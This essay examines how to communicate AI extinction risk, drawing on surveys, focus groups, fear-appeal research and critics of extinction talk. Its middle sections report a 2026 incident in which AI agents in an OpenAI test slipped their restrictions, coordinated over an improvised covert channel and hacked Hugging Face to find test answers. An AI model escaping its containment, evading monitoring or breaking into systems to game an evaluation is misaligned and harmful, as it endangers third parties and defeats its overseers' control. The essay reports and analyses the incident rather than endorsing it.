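The rise in the median from 50% to 70% is smaller than it sounds. Attendees picked one of seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% (midpoint 50%) to 60–80% (midpoint 70%). The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range than before, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

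The averages hide a pattern that depends on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining attendee had heard nothing at all before.

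So the newcomers moved most, and no self-described expert moved up. There were only ten experts, and the fall among them comes from two people, which is too little evidence to claim that such talks put experts off. The experts had presumably met the arguments before, so it is less surprising that they hardly moved. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result. AI experts who read articles on AI safety mostly liked them, and their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

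The people who chose to come were unusually worried before anyone spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of only 5%. Of the attendees, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

The study also had no control group, and people gave their second answers right after listening to Soares, a co-author. Some may have wanted to be agreeable, even in an anonymous survey. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave before the second, the reported rise is too large. Attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when an hour of argument might have changed what they meant by "a great deal".

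The study is also of limited use to a campaigner deciding how to open a speech, because nobody at Harvard heard a softened version. The event shows that newcomers who choose to come can hear the extinction argument, with objections, and leave more worried, but it can't show that plain speaking works better than another approach. Soares also didn't open with extinction. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), he began by asking the audience to imagine mad scientists who breed highly intelligent razor crabs and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons.

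### The book's reception

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the *New York Times* best-seller lists. Critics disagreed about it, according to the article of the same name on Kris Yotam's wiki. The *New Yorker* put it on a list of the year's best books so far. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual, which is roughly the reaction that advocates of a softer message fear.

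Soares was more interested in the endorsements, but to his credit he also reports the refusals. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. National security professionals were much more willing. He recalls approaching seven, five of whom gave strong praise and one qualified praise. The qualified praise came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre. Shanahan doubted that AI's current course would lead to extinction but still wanted precautions against the worst case.

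Soares takes the endorsements as fairly solid evidence that people are ready for blunt talk. They do count against the idea that serious people stop listening when they hear the word "extinction". However, endorsing a book is a much smaller commitment than supporting a worldwide shutdown. The friend who helped draft SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising but wouldn't go as far as Soares, because a message that works in 2025 might still have failed in 2023.

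There is little evidence that the book changed policy. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but added that it was not yet clear how far this would lead to action. The clearest sign of its influence is a bill from Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* (Office of Rep. Sherman) cites the book's title as a summary of the risk and credits Soares as a consultant on the bill.

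The bill doesn't fit MIRI's theory well, though. Sherman accepts the danger in its starkest form, yet his bill would fund research into ways of monitoring AI systems for self-awareness and goals of their own, and set up a programme at the federal standards agency. His office talks of spending "a few million" dollars and thinks a pause is unlikely ever to happen. Understanding the danger may be necessary for a strong law, as MIRI believes, but in this case it wasn't sufficient.

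In September 2026, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed a report that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. This proposal was much closer to MIRI's goal. By then another senator was questioning OpenAI about a test that had led to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. That incident is at least as plausible an influence on Sanders's plan as the book.

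### The charge of distraction

Many researchers who study AI's present harms think that talk of extinction is itself harmful. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, considers an AI takeover very unlikely and told *El País* that dwelling on it "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on AI ethics, regards the extinction story as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather work on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy.

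The journal *Nature* joined the critics in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, which disagrees with the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors thought that such narratives encouraged countries to race for AI and let a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of risk while others went unheard.

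Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the charge as a formal argument. Its first premise is that extinction talk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The second premise is that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI is doing now.

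They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT explains that growth better than the alarm does, and it also explains the alarm. Executives had influence over policy long before anyone worried about extinction. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing the one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement.

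Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might pay to clean up training data, which someone worried about superintelligence might consider useless. They show that politicians kept dealing with present harms, but not that politicians did as much as they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the lead authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

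The charge is easier to test on individual members of the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

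If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the existential headlines should be less concerned about immediate harms than the control group. On the whole they weren't:

| What people rated after existential headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12, not significant |
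| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (second), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (second), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69, enough that a few differences will look significant by chance.

The last row contains the only result that favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought that immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they occurred. After the correction, this effect fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). It disappeared in the larger third experiment, but that experiment included no Britons, so nobody has retested the British half of the second experiment's sample. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent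 evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading and a bit more careful than their title.

In the third experiment, people in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. An extinction headline slightly raised worry about existential risk without displacing worry about immediate harms.

This answers a popular version of the charge, but not the version most of the critics hold. Gebru and the editors of *Nature* were talking about who gets consulted and what institutions spend their time on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. It cites Hoes and Gilardi's result alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave out documented harms. It treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention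 as an open question. A newspaper reader can worry about both kinds of harm, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which emphasised existential risk, is probably the critics' best example, although Swoboda and colleagues think it natural for an international meeting to concentrate on global dangers.

Some members of the public raised a different objection about priorities. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans who disagreed with the 2023 statement to explain why, many cited "other priorities", meaning nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Forty-three percent of the younger dissenters gave this kind of answer, against 28% of the older ones. The statement itself named pandemics and nuclear war, which more or less invited people to rank AI against them.

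About 23% of the dissenters denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it wasn't a threat yet. Only about 3% mentioned science fiction. This is mildly encouraging for people who state the risk plainly, since they are often told they will sound like a film plot. But the dissenters gave these answers early in the debate, when it was easier to say that AI wasn't a threat yet.

### The charge of hype and self-interest

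Another common suspicion is that the warnings are good for business. An executive who says that a product could end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. British parliamentarians raised this suspicion with ControlAI, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). García Martínez calls it a fair concern but answers that many of the people giving the warning have nothing to gain from it. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and some employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

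The critics disagree about what the companies want. Gebru and *Nature*'s editors think extinction talk helps companies avoid regulation of what they do now. Critics on the American right think it helps them obtain regulation that will burden their smaller competitors, a form of regulatory capture. J.D. Vance, who became vice-president in 2025, has said that AI rules would "entrench the tech incumbents". Senator Ted Cruz worried instead that regulation would set the United States behind China. A company could want both light rules for its current products and expensive licences for newcomers, but then the critics need to show which laws the warnings have helped it get.

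Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives in the tobacco and energy industries played down the dangers of their products because frightened politicians tend to regulate. An AI company that deliberately spread fear would be taking a strange risk with its own future.

The charge of self-interest makes little sense against MIRI, since no AI company would profit from a law that shut down frontier development everywhere. It is a bigger problem for how ControlAI makes its case. García Martínez found that if she simply told parliamentarians that AI poses an extinction risk, they would ask her to prove it. So she shows them the Center for AI Safety's statement and points out the company heads who signed it. Those signatures make the warning credible to a busy politician, but they also make it look like marketing. A campaigner could show only the academics' names, but would have to leave out the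 striking fact that the people building the technology signed too.

An ulterior motive doesn't make a warning false. If an executive exaggerates the danger to attract investors, that is a reason to discount the executive's word and look for evidence elsewhere.

### The charge that a popular movement would backfire

Some critics who worry about catastrophic risk still don't want a mass campaign. Anton Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before the book in September 2025, predicted that a popular movement would do more harm than good. A movement needs simple, stable demands to hold together, but experts keep changing their minds about which rules would make AI safer. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, its demand would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits when the numbers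 justify it, but no equivalent figure shows whether the risk of extinction has gone down.

Leicht expects other causes to gradually take over the agenda. Complicated arguments about loss of control won't draw large protests, so organisers will turn to anger about jobs, inequality, the environment and large companies, which are easier to campaign on.

He also thinks a manufactured movement would undermine the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht credits this partly to their belief that opposition from the populist right was genuine. If AI safety funders had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one. Finally, he expects the public would judge sober policy experts by the movement's worst moments. Leicht accepts that radical activists can help moderates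 when people can tell the two apart, but he doubts they could here, because the same donors would probably fund both.

ControlAI's video campaign shows why astroturfing is a real concern. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. One video in the genre was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, defends the method by saying that the public has a "massive awareness gap" and gets much of its information from creators. That defense is reasonable, but an opponent could easily describe the campaign as paid alarmism.

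Supporters of a movement told Leicht that votes count no matter who inspired them. He answers that politicians care about a few thousand activists only as a sign of the wider public mood, and that activists recruited by a funder are a poor sign of it.

The plain speakers have a better reply to Leicht's point about changing demands. He complains that AI safety has no goal as bold and simple as Britain's departure from the European Union, but a ban on superintelligence is such a goal, and it doesn't depend on how companies train their models this year. His argument about drift therefore applies more to campaigns that begin with jobs or electricity bills than to those that state the extinction risk from the start. MIRI also isn't building the kind of movement he describes, since its strategy rules out investing in protests and grassroots organising and treats public opinion mainly as a way to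 influence policymakers.

Leicht would prefer several narrow groups, each speaking for people with a definite stake. He cites Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material, and suggests similar groups for workers or artists. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also found little unity among striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and researchers who write about the singularity. One interviewee thought regular meetings might produce a common aim, though many others were sceptical.

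### Threats and violence

In 2026 an attack on the chief executive of an AI company gave critics a more serious charge, that someone who sincerely believes a few companies are about to kill everyone could see violence against them as self-defence, or as sacrificing one life to save many, as in the trolley problem. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public Discord server, under a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

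Anyone can join a public server, and we can't tell from one suspect's posts whether the rhetoric made the attack more likely or gave an already violent person a cause. Transformer also described people outside the AI safety movement as celebrating the attack and insiders as condemning it, which suggests that hostility to AI companies doesn't depend on a belief in extinction. Still, anyone who tells the public that everyone will die needs to answer the charge, because a large enough audience will include a few people prone to violence.

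The usual answer is that violence is wrong and also couldn't work. MIRI's plan depends on governments acting together, since any country or company left out could keep building AI. Injuring one executive wouldn't stop the others, and it would make it much harder for a legislator to publicly agree with the people who gave the warning. A speaker who describes the danger but not that plan leaves listeners to think of their own remedy.

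## The case for leading from present harms to catastrophe through a real incident

Some campaigners think a speaker can discuss everyday worries and catastrophe in the same message, as long as a real incident connects them. The speaker begins with harms the audience already worries about, describes a case in which an AI system misbehaved, and then raises catastrophe. The message ends by proposing specific rules, so that listeners don't have to invent a remedy themselves.

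Engagious, a firm that runs focus groups, tested this approach in the summer of 2026 on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It recommends four steps:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans all by itself.
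4. Rules: the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, labs would have to report worrying incidents, and companies would need a "kill switch" for a crisis. The government would also tighten export controls on AI chips, let states pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and give citizens more say over data centres.

### Two rounds of dial tests

In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see how they react to each part of a message. Engagious expected that talking about present harms would earn a speaker enough credibility to bring up catastrophe, but it didn't in the July groups. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its claims about catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, although similar names help ControlAI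 with British parliamentarians.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and it horrified many of them. Engagious reports that the catastrophic risks, which had sounded like fearmongering in July, now seemed plausible. Participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They seem to have used these stories to make sense of a real event.

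Engagious also played its groups an optimistic script from the opposing side. The groups didn't believe much of what it promised about health, food and the economy, or that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. A real opponent could make a stronger case by arguing that the Hugging Face story was exaggerated, as several critics have since done.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account of testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but meant to keep them off the internet. The agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, found ways around the restrictions. They set up an improvised message board to share what they discovered, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test, but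 none of this improved their scores.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently with a contractor from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that the agents coordinated a hack lasting several days. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 1,200 agents found an illicit way to communicate and that 700 of them worked together on the attack.

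The intruder is known to have reached only several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's delay in noticing looks worse. Its security alert came on 19 July, about a week after the agents had got into Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had told the public about the intrusion. An internal team had seen some of the early signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know what those signs meant.

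OpenAI and METR published these findings on 26 August, six days after the last focus group, so the August participants judged a story based on earlier, less complete accounts.

### What else changed between July and August

Engagious gives no sample size and doesn't name a client. It also didn't assign people at random to the two scripts, so the July and August groups may have differed to begin with.

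A bigger problem is that Engagious changed several things at once. Besides replacing the executives with the incident, the August script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed some sceptics. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users hadn't believed about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The news had changed too. Early in August, thezvi's blog post *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* described Anthropic's discovery that its own models had hacked into real companies during tests.

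Removing the executives could explain much of the change among conservatives. Someone who distrusts Sam Altman may hear a warning from him as a sales pitch. If so, a script with neither the executives nor the incident might also have done better than the July one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to four scripts, with or without the executives and with or without the incident.

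Engagious seems to have opened with present harms both times, so its tests can't show whether that opening helps. Adding a script that leaves those harms out could test this. Some communicators already omit them. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer website, starts with the agents and says their actions would have been "multiple felonies" if they had been human. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* uses the same events to argue that people are losing control of AI agents.

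National polls don't show a large shift in opinion after the incident. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults in September, in which 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. A change that small could be chance and, if real, could also be due to other events, such as an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over the risk of extinction. Many people also took the danger seriously before the incident. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) found that most Americans said AI could threaten civilisation more than three years before the August groups met.

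### Support for the rules didn't depend on fear

The July participants supported all six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which makes it less clear why a campaign for those rules should mention catastrophe at all.

A much larger survey supports the same conclusion. In January 2026, six months before the break-in, the Institute for Family Studies asked almost 6,200 Americans when AI companies should face major fines. Sixty-nine percent of voters supported fines if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% supported them if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Support for fines over the power plant tended to be even higher in the Republican-leaning states surveyed. Voters supported these fines without needing to hear about a real case or think one was likely.

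A campaign might still want to raise catastrophe because doing so could make people treat AI as a higher priority, or win support for costlier measures such as a halt to frontier development, which isn't among the six rules. Engagious doesn't report on either effect, so campaigners who share MIRI's aims can take little encouragement from these groups.

Conservatives were "grudgingly willing" to accept regulation after hearing about present and future dangers. They were more receptive to specific rules than to the idea of "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. In a May poll reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), nearly 8 in 10 registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Both findings can be true, because people can want the government to deal with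 a problem and still dislike the thought of a new agency. Advocates may therefore do better to describe a specific rule without using the word "regulation".

Liberals liked the specific rules too, though some expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. A more frightening account of the danger wouldn't settle these doubts about response efficacy, but it might settle them to explain who would inspect the labs and what would happen to a lab that failed.

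Conservatives were particularly worried about China, and some asked what would bind it if the United States restrained itself. Most of the conservative men who raised this supported a binding international agreement. Campaigners shouldn't count on similar support from Republicans generally, since 6 in 10 in the Fox News poll preferred the United States to act independently on AI rules. The men in the focus groups had just thought through why acting alone might fail, which poll respondents weren't asked to do.

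The incident also supports some of the six rules better than others. It clearly supports incident reporting. It supports a kill switch only if someone is monitoring the system, because a company can't stop activity it hasn't noticed. A government test before release might have missed the main model involved, which was a research model OpenAI never intended to release. Chip exports and data centres have nothing to do with what happened. Members of Congress concentrated on measures more closely connected to the incident. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes bills on shutdown powers and independent audits within days of OpenAI's disclosure.

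### Whether a closer danger changes minds

Supporters of this approach could explain the August result by psychological distance. A danger can seem remote because it is far off in time, far away, unlikely, or happens to other kinds of people. The Hugging Face story makes loss of control less remote in time and likelihood, since something like it has already happened. It does little to bring the danger closer in place or to people unlike those affected, because the victim was another AI company. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky the victims weren't ordinary people. Present harms may help with these two kinds of distance, because a child's chatbot or a threatened job is already close.

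This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that people who feel closer to a danger will want the government to do more about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with two preregistered experiments on subjects other than AI (cyberattacks on satellites and cuts to American science funding).

Their system asks people about their circumstances and uses the answers to write the opening of a story about their own life. In one opening from the science experiment, the participant has to wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to training grants. Participants then continued the story for about six minutes, while the system suggested short continuations that they could accept or ignore. One comparison group read an expert-written story on the same issue. Another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

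The table shows how much more the people who wrote about their own lives felt the risk was close, and how much more they supported action, in standard deviations:

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
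| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10, not significant | 0.67 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, 0.36 means that the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the expert's story. The equivalent figures for policy attitudes are about 56% for science funding and 71% for satellites. The writing made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount but changed views on satellites much more than views on science funding, so making a danger feel close doesn't guarantee that people will want a different policy.

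Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect people already had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and people's ideology predicted their views on it better. In the science experiment, participants who knew little about the subject did change their policy views, by 0.32 against the expert's story, while the others' views hardly changed.

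The gap may also come partly from differences in the questions. The science experiment measured attitudes with only two questions, one about how much American science had benefited the respondent over the past decade. A story about a future delay gives people little reason to change that answer. The satellite experiment used seven questions about importance, spending and voting, and those answers seem much easier for a story to influence.

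It's hard to say which of the two subjects AI resembles. It gets heavy news coverage, as science funding does, but the parties don't differ much on whether protecting the public should come before innovation. Most of the August participants had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in, which probably made their views easier to change. Newcomers at the Harvard event also changed their views more than people who already knew the arguments. If this holds generally, a campaign can expect the story to become somewhat less persuasive as more people learn of it. Neither Engagious nor Ashkinaze and colleagues report whether the effects lasted.

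After the satellite experiment, participants' most common complaint was implausibility, and one called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet policy views changed most in that experiment. This counts a little against Engagious's explanation that conservatives rejected the July script because catastrophe seemed implausible, since people can apparently complain that a story is far-fetched and still respond to it. Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy, and others said the story hadn't explained how policy could prevent the attack. A speaker who tells the Hugging Face story therefore needs to explain how a proposed rule would have changed the outcome.

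### When the incident is old or looks exaggerated

The August groups suggest that a real incident can be useful even when it is no longer in the news. Most participants hadn't heard about the break-in three or four weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, so the story didn't depend on their remembering the headlines. An older case might work as well if it is real and new to the listener. But nobody seems to have tested a year-old case, and listeners might reasonably ask whether the company has fixed the problem since.

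New cases have been frequent so far, and the ones at Anthropic came to light within weeks. But Cotra, who calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, thinks it might be the last one. If it is, campaigners will have to keep using old incidents while the danger grows. If break-ins instead continue for a long time with little visible damage, people might come to expect them to end well.

It is a more serious difficulty when people come to think that an incident was exaggerated. Many already think so, for different reasons:

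- Some critics suspected marketing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replies that OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up with law enforcement involved.
- Others blamed people, not the AI. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) argued that engineers had disabled safeguards, watched a model exploit a weakness and let the test continue.
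- Some objected to the way others retold it. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, attacked a viral post by a podcaster who had written of "secret AI civilizations". The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Marcus quotes, also called the post misleading but agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things".

By late October, Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thought that panicked first reactions had already done lasting damage.

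The theory that the incident was a marketing stunt is weak. Hugging Face, the victim, published its own disclosure before OpenAI said anything, which would be odd for a stunt. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also mentions a report to law enforcement. The view that people were to blame is partly right. OpenAI admits that it reduced the safeguards and missed early signs, but by its account it did not watch the attack happen, because the monitoring that would have caught it wasn't running.

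The engineers' carelessness doesn't make the agents' behaviour less worrying, since careless people will also be in charge of future AI systems. Later findings also made the incident look bigger in some respects. Cotra had expected a few separate escapes but found hundreds of agents working together. The agents' hacking skill was less surprising. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) notes that experts and benchmarks had already suggested the leading models could do this.

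Townhall's article matters for this approach because Townhall writes for conservatives, the audience that Engagious thought the story had won over. Conservatives who accept its version have less reason to believe that AI could threaten humanity on its own, but they may be just as keen to hold OpenAI responsible. Townhall itself asked whether the people in charge would be held accountable. Timnit Gebru, who regards extinction talk as a diversion, made a similar demand in The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), complaining that the press was discussing "rogue" models rather than what OpenAI had done. The dispute over the incident is therefore a much bigger problem for the step about catastrophe than for the step about rules.

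Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. He said that people would demand transparency and stronger guardrails rather than marvel at the chemistry. Listeners can accept this comparison without deciding whether the models went "rogue".

Details make a story vivid, but they also give people something specific to reject. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common thing participants praised and also the second most common they criticised. Campaigners who say that AI agents built a civilisation are taking that risk for little benefit, because OpenAI's own admissions are alarming enough and much harder for an opponent to dispute.

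## Whether frightening messages change beliefs, policy support and action

The belief that fear doesn't persuade people is much older than the argument about AI. Psychologists have tested frightening messages about tooth decay, smoking and road accidents on volunteers since the 1950s, and they still disagree about the effects. Organisations that use this research disagree too. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they are ineffective.

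Most of the disagreement is about people who are frightened but don't think they can do anything about the danger. Many people who hear that AI could kill everyone are probably in that position, so the health research is relevant to warnings about AI.

### How people are supposed to respond to a threat

In 1992 Kim Witte, a communication researcher, published the extended parallel process model, which is still the standard theory of fear appeals. It describes how someone responds to a warning:

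1. They judge the threat, meaning how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge the remedy. They consider whether it works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If they believe in the remedy, they try to reduce the danger, for instance by getting a vaccine or looking for more information.
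4. If they don't believe in it, they try to reduce the fear instead. They avoid the subject, play it down or reject the message.

Witte calls the third step danger control and the fourth fear control. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives an example of fear control, in which drivers who have seen a warning persuade themselves that they can text safely. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* draws the usual lesson that any threat should come with clear, credible information about what to do.

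Witte thought that people switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear once the threat seems greater than their ability to deal with it. If so, a scarier message should help when the audience trusts the remedy and do harm when the audience doesn't.

The model doesn't fit AI perfectly, because Witte was thinking mostly of people who can protect themselves, for example by getting vaccinated. A phone call to a senator protects people only if the bill passes and the law then prevents the disaster. Someone who gives the bill a one-in-five chance of passing, and the law a one-in-four chance of working if passed, sees a one-in-twenty chance of both. They may also doubt that their own call will make any difference.

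### One warning with and without a remedy

Here is an invented warning: "Companies are building AI that will be far more capable than people. Some of the scientists who invented this technology think it could escape our control and kill everyone, including your children."

A campaigner could end it without a remedy: "Nobody knows how to prevent this, and nobody is stopping them."

Or the campaigner could offer one: "A bill before the Senate would stop companies from training more powerful systems until outside inspectors approve them. We already require this for aircraft and medicines. Your senator is undecided, and calls changed two votes last month. A call takes two minutes, and here is the number."

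A parent who takes either version seriously will judge the threat to be high. The version without a remedy leaves the parent afraid with nothing to do, and Witte's model predicts that they will change the subject or decide that the scientists are exaggerating. In the version with the remedy, the comparison with aircraft and the two changed votes give the parent reason to think a call could work, and the phone number makes calling easy.

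But the remedy helps only if the parent believes in it, and the opening makes that harder. If AI might be too capable for its own makers to control, it isn't obvious that a government inspector could do better. A campaigner could instead ask for a worldwide ban, which would more clearly remove the danger if every country obeyed it, but the parent may doubt that getting every country to obey is politically possible.

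### What the health experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of the evidence, contradicts the blanket claim that fear fails. It is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, and covers 248 samples with 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The review combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one measure.

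The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, which means that the average person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. Some messages and audiences showed larger effects than others:

| Message or audience | Average effect | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Message says the remedy works or is easy to carry out | 0.43 | 92 |
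| Message says neither | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| University students | 0.34 | 145 |
| General population | 0.14 | 45 |

Effects of this size can matter a lot when few people would otherwise act. Suppose that 5% of an audience would phone a senator without any message, and that willingness to phone follows a bell curve. An effect of 0.21 would raise the share to about 7.6%, and an effect of 0.43 to about 11%. Assuming that these effects carry over to political phone calls is generous, but the example shows why a campaign might use a message that doesn't change what most people do.

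A frightening message about AI may also be better at prompting a one-off action, such as signing a petition, than a repeated one, such as attending meetings for a year. However, the evidence for this difference comes from comparing separate studies, so the messages about one-off actions may have differed from those about repeated actions in other ways.

The result for the general population is less encouraging for campaigners because its margin of error runs from zero, meaning no effect, to 0.29. Participants across all the samples averaged about 23 years old, so the overall figure may not apply to an electorate.

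Tannenbaum and colleagues also distinguished the severity of a harm from the recipient's susceptibility to it. Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain. Messages that also stressed susceptibility did change behaviour. Extinction warnings describe about the worst harm possible, but usually include much less about how the listener might die. *Reactions to threatening health messages* (2012) describes severity messages more negatively, as popular but often ineffective or counterproductive.

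Making a message more frightening doesn't seem to help beyond a certain point. In 21 samples that compared several levels of fear, the most frightening messages worked about as well as the moderate ones. The estimate was imprecise, but it gives campaigners little reason to add gruesome detail to a warning that is already frightening. It also gives little support to the claim that extreme warnings drive people away.

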